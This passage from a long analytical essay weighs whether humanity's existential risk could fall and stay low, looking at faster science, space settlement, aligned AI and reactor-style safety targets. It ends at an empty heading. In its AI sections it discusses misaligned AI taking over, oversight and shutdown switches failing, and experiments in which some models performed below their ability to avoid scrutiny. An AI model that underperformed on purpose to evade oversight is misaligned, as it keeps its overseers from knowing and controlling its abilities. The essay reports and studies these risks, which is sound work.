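
Clancy weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered viruses. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But science may soon make deadly viruses much easier to engineer, and Clancy calls the period after this happens the "time of perils". Faster science would make both the benefits and the danger arrive sooner.

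If the new danger could not end civilisation, it would have to kill about an extra 0.15% of the world's people each year, or about 12 million at today's population, to outweigh the benefits. To judge how likely this is, Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people debated and forecast existential risks. About half were experts on the subject, and the others were "superforecasters", who had done well at predicting short-term events. Both groups' forecasts imply far fewer deaths than the break-even level, although the experts' figure is about 20 times as high as the superforecasters'.

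The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the experts are right, then in one version of Clancy's model, speeding up science does more harm than good as long as the future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being, or 1v. The future passes that threshold even on the Simple Model with a constant risk of 20%, where it is worth 4v. If the superforecasters are right, as Clancy is inclined to think, the future would have to be worth vastly more to justify slowing down.

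People who accept the time of perils hypothesis think the future is worth vastly more, so they have a strong reason to worry about faster science unless it would also end the danger sooner. Clancy considers this possibility, and the tournament provides a little evidence about it. The experts' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. This implies a risk of about 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050, but only about 0.05% a year over the next 50 years. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply almost no fall, from about 0.06% to 0.05% a year.

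The experts seem to expect something like a time of perils in biology, but the sevenfold fall in risk that their forecasts imply is less than one order of magnitude. Medians for three dates are also only a rough guide, and a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity is far from an existential catastrophe.

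## Would settling other planets make humanity that safe?

Settling other planets might protect humanity by leaving survivors elsewhere when a catastrophe happens, whereas greater wisdom or wealth would have to make catastrophes rarer.

Sagan drew this conclusion straight after introducing the time of perils. *High risk, low reward* quotes him as writing that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring for the most practical of reasons, "staying alive". Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, gives the same reason for settling Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) makes the strongest claim, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that the Earth's biosphere is a single system, and that a single system is more fragile than several. He cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity in any given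 year is about one in 100 million. Even at that rate, a peaceful and careful civilisation would almost certainly not last a billion years on the Earth unless it learned to deflect asteroids.

The argument is about the survival of the species, and settling other planets would do little for the people left on Earth. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that a refuge can work without room for a mass evacuation. It must be able to survive without deliveries from Earth, though, and a research station or a mining town might never be able to do that.

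### When settlements fail independently

Suppose humanity lives in m settlements, counting the Earth as one. Each has a 20% risk of destruction per century, and a disaster in one has no effect on the others. The probability of losing all of them in the same century is 0.2^m, so each additional settlement divides the risk by five. For six settlements, the risk is 0.0064%, about 3.5 orders of magnitude below the risk to a single settlement.

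The pessimist needs this kind of fall in risk. If the six settlements were in place after two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 250v, even if later centuries were no more valuable than this one.

The calculation assumes that survivors resettle every lost world before the next century begins. If they never did, the last of the six settlements would fail after about eleven centuries on average. With resettlement, humanity would last more than 15,000 centuries on average. The settlements therefore need enough industry to found new ones as well as sustain themselves.

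Ord makes a related point in a comment on JordanStone's online essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). For humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely, the number of independent settlements only has to grow very slowly, with the logarithm of time. If humanity started with one settlement and added another every century, the risk of losing them all would be 20% in the first century, 4% in the second, 0.8% in the third, and so on. The chance of that never happening would be about 76%.

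### When one disaster reaches them all

Now add a common risk, c, of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once. The total risk per century is

1 - (1 - c)(1 - 0.2^m),

which can never be lower than c.

| Settlements | No common risk | Common risk of 0.01% | Common risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 0.016% | 1.0% |
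| 12 | 0.0000004% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With a common risk of 1%, settlements beyond the first few make almost no difference. In the earlier example, the value of the cut in risk falls from 250v to 1.6v. Resettlement can't help either, because a common disaster would leave no survivors to resettle other planets.

A shared danger can matter even if it doesn't destroy every settlement. Suppose that in one century out of ten, a war or an epidemic raises the risk to each settlement to 65%, while in the other nine the risk is 15%. Each settlement's average risk is still 20%, but the average probability of losing all six in the same century is now about 0.75%, more than a hundred times as high as when the losses are independent.

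*Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall 2024) quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord concludes that settling space would not be enough to eliminate existential risk. Ord writes that disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another, and that hostile AI and vacuum collapse would probably affect them all. Vacuum collapse is a speculative event in which a bubble of altered space expands at the speed of light and destroys all matter in its path.

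The common risk may also grow with the number of settlements, since each one might cause a disaster that destroys all the others. Ord gives an example in his comments on JordanStone's essay. Suppose every planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. The total risk is lowest with about six planets, at roughly seven in a million per century. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is about 63% per century.

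Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, and six planets would still be an excellent result for the pessimist. The model is a problem mainly for people who expect humanity to fill the galaxy, but the largest estimates of the future's value depend on that expectation. Ord suggests that most settlements could be of kinds that can't cause such a disaster, such as robotic outposts or societies with simple technology.

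The model also depends on there being some weapon or accident that no settlement could survive. JordanStone lists candidates, including self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations, and gives vacuum collapse a 50% chance of being possible. Lukas Finnveden replied that this figure came from a survey question about whether vacuum collapse was possible in principle. The respondents gave a much lower probability that any technology could trigger it. Finnveden also thought an advanced civilisation could probably detect and destroy hostile machines before they became too numerous.

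### Which dangers would settlement remove?

Thorstad's main objection is that settling other planets protects best against the dangers that contribute least to existential risk. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all dangers. Removing every natural danger would lower the total from 16.67% to about 16.66%.

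Even if settlement also removed the risks from climate change and nuclear war, which are about one in a thousand each, the total risk would still be about 16.5%. Most of the remaining risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold out against a machine that had taken control of Earth. He also thinks people capable of designing a disease to kill everyone on Earth could probably get it to other planets.

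The objection is weaker for diseases than for AI. A laboratory accident would not send a virus to Mars, and many infections would become apparent during a journey of several months. A deliberate attacker could plan around this, for example by using a disease with a long incubation period. But even if settlement removed every danger except AI, the risk over the next century would still be 10% by Ord's estimate. If that risk recurred every century, the future after the perilous period would be worth only 9v. It would be worth far more if AI turned out to be a transition risk.

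Rendall replies that distant settlements would not all be equally exposed. A hostile AI or a destructive ideology can travel as a signal, but somebody has to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to escape these dangers, and might refuse all contact. Only a few would have to succeed. If each settlement had a 5% chance of isolating itself completely, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40% with ten settlements and 95% with sixty.

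A commenter called titotal objected that a hostile AI would not need a receiver, because sending an automated weapon to a colony is much easier than sending the colonists. Distances within the Solar System also offer little defence, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to pursue hermits across the Solar System. titotal answered that an AI that wanted every available resource would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto as to attack an isolated tribe on Earth.

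Isolation also conflicts with resettlement. A settlement that avoids all contact escapes some disasters that would strike many settlements at once, but nobody will come to rebuild it after a disaster of its own. If its own people and technology pose a 20% risk of destroying it each century, it will last only about five centuries on average. To gain from both isolation and resettlement, a settlement would have to stay isolated while others were in danger and then emerge to replace them.

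*Security Among The Stars*, a detailed case for settlement as protection, acknowledges that settlements become less economically viable as they become more secure. Trade makes a colony cheaper to run, but it can also make it dependent on Earth. Another of Rendall's readers pointed out that settlers on other planets probably couldn't live without technology at least as advanced as today's. This counts against Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology.

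### Would it come soon enough?

Distances between stars offer more protection than distances between planets. A signal takes years to arrive and a weapon usually takes longer, so a settlement might have time to prepare. Within the Solar System, signals take minutes or hours, a delay that Ćirković himself calls "rather trivial". But Thorstad thinks humanity will not spread to enough star systems for "many millennia", which is far too late to end a short perilous period.

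Rendall accepts that humanity might destroy itself first but denies that this is certain. Forecasts also suggest that interstellar travel could begin much sooner than Thorstad's remark implies. JordanStone reports that the median forecast for the first interstellar mission on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2248, with a 25% chance of one by 2116. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a century to reach Epsilon Eridani, one of the nearer stars. If the mission launched in 2248, the first settlers could arrive around 2350. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have roughly an even chance of surviving until then.

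One colony would not be enough. David Mathers, who started the online discussion of replies to Thorstad, guesses there is at least a 25% chance that existential risk will fall below one in 100,000 per century once there are about sixty colonies around different stars, all with plans to expand. With a thousand colonies, he expects the risk to be much lower. His reasons are that humans have already survived for a very long time, that most dangers other than AI seem to threaten only one planet, and that nothing can spread faster than light.

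We can learn little from humanity's long survival about technologies that nobody has yet built. The guess also implies that colonies rarely endanger one another. With sixty colonies, the total risk stays below one in 100,000 per century only if each colony has less than about one chance in six million per century of destroying all sixty. In Ord's model, going from sixty colonies to a thousand would raise the risk.

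Even if the guess is right, its importance depends on how long the sixty colonies take to build. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century until they exist and then falls to one in 100,000. If they take ten centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 270v. If they take twenty, it is worth about 29v, and if they take fifty, about 0.1v. Thorstad's objection is therefore decisive if "many millennia" is right, but not if the expansion takes one millennium. Mathers also says people may never build the colonies, because nobody on Earth would gain much from settlements so far away.

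Settlements within the Solar System could come sooner, but even short delays matter. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers a 1% risk spread evenly over a century and a refuge with a 90% chance of surviving the disaster. A refuge that was ready at once would lower the risk by 0.9 percentage points, but one that took thirty years to become independent of Earth would lower it by only 0.63 points. The paper offers these numbers only as an illustration, and they apply only to dangers that do not reach the refuge.

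An article in Scientific American argues that a settlement on Mars is unlikely to be self-sufficient any time soon, and that food security, pandemic preparedness and asteroid deflection are much cheaper ways to lower the risk. Mars may also have become a less immediate goal, since Ars Technica reported in February 2026 that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, as quoted on the blog page *Mars as a refuge for humanity?* (2024).

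### Would settlers go to war?

Some critics think settlement would make humanity less safe. Torres (2018), writing in *Nautilus*, argues that people on different worlds would gradually become different species, with different minds, cultures and political systems, and would find it hard to trust each other. Each would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat. On Earth, governments limit this spiral by enforcing laws, but no government could keep order between stars when a message takes twenty years to arrive. Deterrence might also fail, because a victim might not know which of the many civilisations had attacked it. A civilisation might then attack first because it feared being attacked later.

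The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that the danger could begin much closer to Earth. Rival worlds might use asteroids as bombs, as a review in the Boston Review explains. Earth would be at a disadvantage in a war with an independent Mars, because launching anything from Earth's surface takes a lot of energy, while dropping something onto it is comparatively easy.

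Ćirković replies that war between stars would be extremely expensive and would strongly favour the defenders. They could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take, and anyone who wanted resources could get them from billions of undefended stars instead. Rendall adds that distance removes reasons to fight as well as the means, since countries that hardly interact seldom go to war. Ćirković also thinks that people on Earth will become much more diverse in any case, and that they could fight each other far more easily at close range.

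These replies are more convincing for distant stars than for Mars. Within the Solar System, weapons could arrive in months, and settlers and people on Earth would still have plenty to fight over. Settling the Solar System is also the stage that matters most if the perilous period is to be short. A reviewer in The Space Review objects that there is little or no evidence about how politics between planets would work, and that *Dark Skies* does not adapt its theories to worlds whose distances from each other constantly change. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of either war or peace.

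*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) concludes that the risk of conflict from spreading across many star systems would outweigh the protection against astronomical disasters, because people can predict such disasters but not how separate civilisations will develop. The paper does not estimate either risk. On Ord's figures, settlement that protected humanity only from natural dangers would do more harm than good over the next century if it added more than one in 10,000 to the risk of a war that destroyed humanity.

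## Could advanced AI bring the risk down and hold it there?

By Ord's estimates, most of this century's existential risk comes from artificial intelligence, and settlements on other planets would do little to stop it. Many defenders of the time of perils hypothesis think that AI could also end the danger. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals people intend. If people build very capable systems and align them, those systems might protect people from pandemics, wars and hostile AI for as long as humanity exists.

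In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions that AI might give one authority enough control over civilisation to manage every risk. He does not assess this argument because it raises too many questions about AI for a single paper.

The argument that advanced AI could bring the risk down and hold it there now seems to be the main one for the hypothesis. Thorstad agreed that it was the most popular in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025. He said that defenders often accept his objections to their other arguments and then point to AI as the one he has not answered. Bentham's Bulldog also relies on it, and Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities describes it as fairly common among people who focus on the risk from AI. These are participants' impressions, but the argument has a clear appeal because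 it directly addresses the danger pessimists fear most and offers a solution that could work within decades.

### Shulman's seven reasons

Defenders often quote a list from Shulman's 2022 comment on the online essay *The discount rate is not zero*. The essay argues that the risk will stay well above zero because old threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and dangerous technology becomes easier to obtain. It estimates that humanity will last about another 8,200 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.2% per century. Shulman replied that if civilisation survives, the rate of catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries.

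Five of Shulman's seven reasons concern technologies that people might develop without advanced AI. Wealth and technology would let people survive any natural disaster. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could live through the nuclear winter. Cheap local production would let an economy recover after a disruption, and space settlements would survive disasters on Earth.

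The other two depend on AI. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources. Advanced technology would also make policies stable. For example, AI police could enforce the same weapons treaties for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable arrangement.

AI might bring the first five sooner, but they would not be enough by themselves, because Ord's estimated 10% risk from AI would remain even if all of them worked perfectly.

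Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a state. A 50% chance gives half the expected length of future that certain success would, which is a small loss when the alternatives differ by many orders of magnitude. A critic therefore has to be almost sure that humanity will never get there. This is correct, but the 50% estimate still depends on how good the seven reasons are.

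One reader doubted that aligned AI could fend off misaligned AI almost every time, and thought this danger alone might carry an extinction risk of 1% to 5% per century. Shulman replied that a rogue AI could grow explosively today because so many resources are unused. The Solar System could support trillions of AI systems for every person alive. Once aligned systems were using those resources, a new rogue AI would have little room to grow and would be vastly outnumbered. Rival states could also jointly build and inspect the systems that enforced their treaties. Shulman put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, leaving aside the possibility that our world is a simulation that someone might switch off.

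The value of reducing risk today depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000v on Shulman's figure for later risk, but only 0.3v to 1.6v if later risk is 1% to 5% per century.

Large numbers of aligned systems are a good defence against a single rogue system, but not against a flaw they all share. If most of them are copies of a few designs, one hidden fault or successful attack could affect them all at once. Adding more copies would not help, just as adding settlements does not help against a disaster that reaches every planet. Shulman assumes in his reply that the systems are trustworthy, so he cannot show that a shared failure is as unlikely as one in a million per century.

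### A danger that humanity faces only once

Defenders of the hypothesis can believe that AI is very dangerous and still expect a long future, because they usually treat the danger as a transition risk, which people face only once. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, pose a state risk, because every year that countries threaten each other with them brings some chance of war.

Whether the risk recurs makes a large difference to the models. If humanity faces a 20% risk every century, it has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. If it faces that risk only once, and no other danger, its chance of surviving is 80%, however long the period.

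But humanity does face other dangers. Suppose that Ord's 10% risk from AI occurs only in this century, while the other dangers recur. For this century's total risk to be one in six, the others must add up to about 7.4% per century. The future after the transition is then worth only 12.5v, and cutting the AI risk by a tenth is worth 0.125v. That is still small, though about twice the 0.056v that the same cut would be worth if the AI risk also recurred every century.

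If surviving the transition also brings the total risk down to one in a million per century, the same cut is worth about 9,300v. So the pessimist needs to show both that the danger from AI will not recur and that AI will remove almost all the other dangers.

The distinction also affects how fast people should develop AI. In this example, delaying the transition by ten years adds a risk of about 0.8% from other causes. If only survival matters, the delay is worthwhile when it gives people time to lower the AI risk from 10% to below about 9.3%.

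### What if people keep building new systems?

The first AI system that could overpower humanity is unlikely to be the last one that people build. If each new generation of systems brings its own danger, humanity faces a long series of dangerous transitions. For example, if a new generation arrives every ten years and each carries a 1% existential risk, the total risk is about 9.6% per century.

A series of transitions is much less dangerous if the risk falls quickly from one generation to the next. Suppose the first generation carries a 10% risk and each later one carries half the previous one's risk. Humanity then has about an 81% chance of surviving all of them, even if the series never ends. If each generation instead carries 90% of the previous one's risk, the chance is about 36%.

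The risk might fall because aligned AI systems help people test and contain the next ones, or because a rogue system has fewer unused resources to exploit. People might also stop developing more advanced systems, either because they agree to stop or because they run out of improvements to make.

*The discount rate is not zero* gives a reason to expect the danger to continue even without new generations of AI. An AI system might be aligned at first and become misaligned later, or someone might steal or manipulate it. People would have to guard it permanently, as they guard nuclear weapons. One reader added that such dangers grow with the number of people and laboratories able to cause an accident.

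### Rethink Priorities' eighteen premises

In a report for Rethink Priorities, Bernard examines a strong version of the argument, in which aligned AI ends the time of perils and the resulting future is so valuable that reducing existential risk outweighs everything else. Bernard divides the argument into four main claims and eighteen premises. The table groups the premises by claim and shows the probability that all the premises in each group are true, assuming they are independent and equally likely.

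| Main claim | Premises | If each is 50% likely | If each is 75% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high now, and people can reduce it | 6 | 1.6% | 18% |
| Aligned AI will make the risk very low and keep it low | 5 | 3.1% | 24% |
| The future will be very large and good | 5 | 3.1% | 24% |
| Morality gives such a future overwhelming weight | 2 | 25% | 56% |
| All four claims | 18 | 0.00038% | 0.56% |

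The five premises about aligned AI matter most for the time of perils hypothesis, and they are among the hardest to defend:

- Aligned AI must be able to deal with every other existential risk. Bernard doubts this for wars between great powers. It may also be false for engineered diseases if attack turns out to be much easier than defence, since preventing attacks might then require more surveillance than people would accept.
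- It must stop misaligned AI from becoming a threat.
- It must stay aligned indefinitely, although attackers may try to corrupt it and its goals may drift.
- No bad actor may ever control it. This is a serious worry if the AI simply does what its developers want.
- No unknown danger may destroy humanity before people or their AI systems can respond.

Words like "indefinitely" and "ever" make these conditions stricter than the models require. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v. But that 0.01% has to cover all five kinds of failure, so each can contribute only about one in 50,000 per century on average.

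Some of the other premises are also doubtful. People who agree that AI should prevent extinction might not agree that it should settle space or create digital minds. The future might also contain enormous numbers of suffering animals, or digital minds that their owners exploit.

Bernard considers it reasonable to have a low credence in the whole case, probably below 1%, because so many of the premises are controversial. Bernard does not defend a probability for each premise and offers the multiplication only as an illustration. (For premises that are each 25% likely, the report gives a product a hundred times too high. The correct figure is about 1.5 in 100 billion.)

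### Is it fair to multiply the premises?

For pessimists, who already believe that the risk is high, the probability of the time of perils hypothesis depends only on the five premises about aligned AI. At 75% each, they give 24%. The product for all eighteen premises is not this probability, because it includes premises about morality and the quality of future lives, which do not affect whether the risk will fall.

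Multiplying also assumes the premises are independent. Suppose AI protection is equally likely to work very well or very badly, and each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true if it works well and a 10% chance if it works badly. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the probability that all five are true is now about 30%, compared with 3% if they were independent. On the same assumptions, all eighteen would have a 7.5% chance of being true together, about 20,000 times the figure in the table.

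Bernard acknowledges that many of the premises are probably correlated. An AI system able to prevent every pandemic and war could probably also stop a rival AI. But some premises make others less likely. If AI is hard to align, as the first group requires, it will probably be hard to keep aligned.

Some premises also have substitutes. If AI could not prevent every pandemic, cheap sensors or isolated settlements might still save humanity. Suppose each of the five premises has a 50% chance of being true, and each has an independent substitute with a 50% chance of working. The probability that, for all five, either the premise is true or its substitute works is then 24%, compared with 3% without substitutes.

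Bernard also mentions the "multiple stage fallacy", the mistake of dividing an outcome into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and trusting the tiny product. Almost any outcome looks improbable when divided into enough steps. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a related point about arguments that AI will destroy humanity. Each argument covers only some of the ways this could happen, so the probability it gives is a lower bound on the total. Bernard's list covers one route to lasting safety, and humanity might get there by another.

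The 50% and 75% were only illustrations, so none of this shows that the hypothesis is probable. But a credence below 1% is much easier to defend for Bernard's whole case than for the claim that AI could make the world safe and keep it safe.

### Does the argument need a singularity?

Thorstad told Into AI Safety that people who expect AI to have such great protective powers need to explain where those powers would come from. He thinks the explanation is usually a singularity, which his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) describes as the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, their intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

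Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and he describes four obstacles to this kind of growth. One is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and labour into it. Another is that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. Eliminating nine tenths of a program's running time makes it only ten times as fast.

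The third obstacle is physical, since chips can take only so much energy before they overheat, and the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

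These objections are strongest against an intelligence explosion that takes months, but the time of perils hypothesis allows a few centuries. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have about a 46% chance of surviving the slower process and 96% for the faster one. But the obstacles might stop AI from ever becoming that capable, in which case more time would not help.

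*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to such criticisms, distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad objected in the interview that the weak version is an entirely different claim and needs its own defence. His objection is fair, but this argument may need only a weaker claim. Shulman's AI police would need to be numerous and trustworthy, but not thousands of times more intelligent than people.

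If Thorstad is right to doubt the singularity, AI is also less dangerous. He points out that slower progress gives people more time to respond and makes it harder for one system to take over the world. Pessimists would then have less reason to put the risk at 20%, but they would also lose their best reason for expecting the other dangers to disappear.

### AI research by AI systems

A singularity would require AI systems to take over the work of improving AI. Thorstad grants that they might approach human intelligence, but he doubts that growth would keep accelerating after that. He accepts that AI systems could keep track of a large body of knowledge better than human researchers, who find this harder as a field grows. But the easiest discoveries would still come first, whether humans or AI systems made them, and later ones would take more work.

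Steps that AI didn't speed up would also limit the pace of research. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only twice as fast. If AI did 99% of the work, research would be a hundred times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks.

Even if AI becomes very capable, it may not make the world safe. Bernard describes futures in which AI makes people richer but no safer, or speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies. AI's skill at research is little evidence that rival governments would trust it to enforce their treaties, or that it would still be aligned after 100,000 years.

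### Staying safe for thousands of years

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive AI for the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. People might ban it. Powerful AI might have no goal that leads it to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal.

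Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. Bernard's eighteen premises, at the same 50% each, gave the good outcome a probability of 0.00038%. That outcome is much less likely than survival in Cappelen and colleagues' account because it requires every premise to be true, whereas survival requires only one safeguard to work.

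If people estimate each safeguard's chance of failure separately, multiplying those estimates makes the chance that all of them fail look too low when the failures are correlated. Suppose each of four safeguards fails half the time overall, but in half of all cases each has a 90% chance of failing and in the other half a 10% chance. The probability that all four fail is then about 33%, compared with about 6% if the failures were independent. Grossi (2025) similarly argues in *What are the odds?* that if we have no idea whether each safeguard will work, the relationships between them make destruction more likely than it first appears.

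Surviving AI also does not guarantee lasting safety. If scientific barriers or a ban keep anyone from building extremely powerful AI, it cannot protect humanity from other dangers. When each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, these two possibilities account for four fifths of the futures in which humanity survives. They account for just over a third if the chances are instead 10% for scientific barriers, 20% for a ban, 50% for harmless goals and 40% for oversight.

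Cappelen and colleagues are especially doubtful about relying on oversight for thousands of years. Human supervisors make mistakes and shutdown switches sometimes fail, so every safeguard leaves some risk, and small risks add up. To have a 90% chance of surviving thirty centuries, humanity would have to keep the risk below about 0.35% per century. The time of perils hypothesis requires a much lower risk than that. If the later risk were 0.35% per century and the perils lasted two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only about 4.6v.

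AI might help by making safety measures improve faster than the dangers grow. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the balance would fluctuate, because new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them. If this caused one dangerous episode per century, each with a 5% chance of destroying humanity, humanity would have about a 21% chance of surviving thirty centuries.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite experiments that give some support to this worry. Some leading models performed below their real ability on certain tasks, which helped them avoid closer scrutiny. People can hardly control a new ability they don't know a system has. The experiments tested particular models, and developers may be able to fix such faults. But if AI did most safety research and had a fault of this kind, safety could fall behind without anyone noticing.

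Critics have suggested that humanity might survive without perfect control of AI. Rory Svarc argues that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since rival countries often coexist. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other because they have comparable power, whereas humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years, even countries might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

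Dung describes a world with many powerful AI systems, in which any system that tried to take over would meet resistance from the others. Humanity might then survive even if most of the systems were misaligned. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth possibility, but warn that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, and that misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even if aligned ones existed. To support the time of perils hypothesis, the balance between the systems would also have to last millions of years.

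Cappelen and colleagues disagree most deeply with Shulman about whether AI development will ever settle down. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable arrangement. Cappelen and colleagues think that safe AI would be unstable, because as long as systems seemed safe, people would be tempted to make them more powerful. A stable arrangement would therefore probably have to limit further development. Cappelen and colleagues point out that accidents have led people to abandon or restrict technologies such as airships and nuclear reactors, but that none of these restrictions has lasted a thousand years. The technologies are too recent for any restriction on them to have lasted that long.

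## How much could such a society leave to chance?

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v, as in the earlier examples, only if the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two perilous centuries and stays there. That is about one in a million per year. This total must include every possible cause of an existential catastrophe, including wars, political upheavals and scientific surprises.

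### Dividing up the total

Engineers divide a total like this among the things that can go wrong. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a hundred different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each may do so at most once in a billion hours.

We can apply the same method to a whole society. Suppose that wars, changes of leader, accidents, discoveries and drifting values each get a fifth of the total, or one in 50,000 per century. The table divides each share by the number of times the event might happen. These numbers are guesses to illustrate the scale, and neither Ord nor Thorstad makes this calculation.

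| Event | Assumed number per century | Highest average chance that one ends in existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Major wars | 10 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Changes of national leader | 4,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| Serious laboratory accidents | 1,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| Inventions and discoveries | 1 million | 1 in 50 billion |
| New generations with different values | 4 | 1 in 200,000 |

Most inventions could never end civilisation, so a few could carry a much higher risk than the average. But one invention with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity would use up the whole century's allowance of risk.

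The limits are even stricter if many people gain the power to end civilisation. If a million actors had that power and nothing else threatened humanity, the chance of each one using it could be no higher than one in ten billion per century.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which would mean at least 10,000 in a world of ten billion. If 10,000 people had the means and each tried once a century, keeping the risk to one in 10,000 per century would require that no more than one attempt in 100 million succeed.

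Restricting access makes the task far easier. If only a thousand people had the means during the century, the chance that any of them wanted to use it would be about one in a thousand, so stopping nine attempts in ten would be enough. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. But this approach fails if the ingredients are already widely available.

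### Safer than a reactor

Regulators set targets for machines whose failure could kill many people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core at or below one in 10,000 per year. The corresponding goal for a large early release of radioactive material is one in 100,000, according to the Electric Power Research Institute. The NRC (1998) also describes an earlier proposal of one in a million for any large release, which its staff studied but did not turn into a working guideline.

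Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), any aircraft failure that would kill several people should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

The next table converts these targets into risks over a century, for one reactor that never shuts down or one aircraft that never lands.

| Target | Stated limit | Risk over a century |
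|---|---|---|
| All of an aircraft's systems | 1 in 10 million per hour | 8.4% |
| Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1% |
| Large early release from a reactor | 1 in 100,000 per year | 0.1% |
| One type of catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in a billion per hour | 0.09% |
| Any large release from a reactor (proposed) | 1 in a million per year | 0.01% |
| Existential catastrophe after the perils | About 1 in a million per year | 0.01% |

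The post-peril society would have to keep existential risk for the whole world as low as the strictest of these targets, which the NRC proposed for a single reactor and never put into practice. Even if each of the 104 reactors once operating in the United States had exactly met the goal for core damage, the chance of at least one damaged core in a century would have been about 65%.

The nuclear industry can survive a reactor accident and learn from it, but humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe in this way. *New Reactors*, a brochure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts that the agency set its safety goals in 1986, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

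A society would also struggle to know whether it was safe enough. People would need about three million years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the risk was below one in a million per year. Even that record would be weak evidence, because only a society that had survived could observe it.

Regulators do not rely on calculated probabilities alone, even for machines. The FAA warns that a calculation is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, because the inputs are uncertain. The NRC's legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", and *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White 2024) explains that the agency has used risk figures to inform its decisions without making them legal requirements. Its new reactor rules still do not define a single standard for "safe enough", according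 to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*. People living after the time of perils would likewise have to judge their safety mainly from how their safeguards worked.

### Watching everyone

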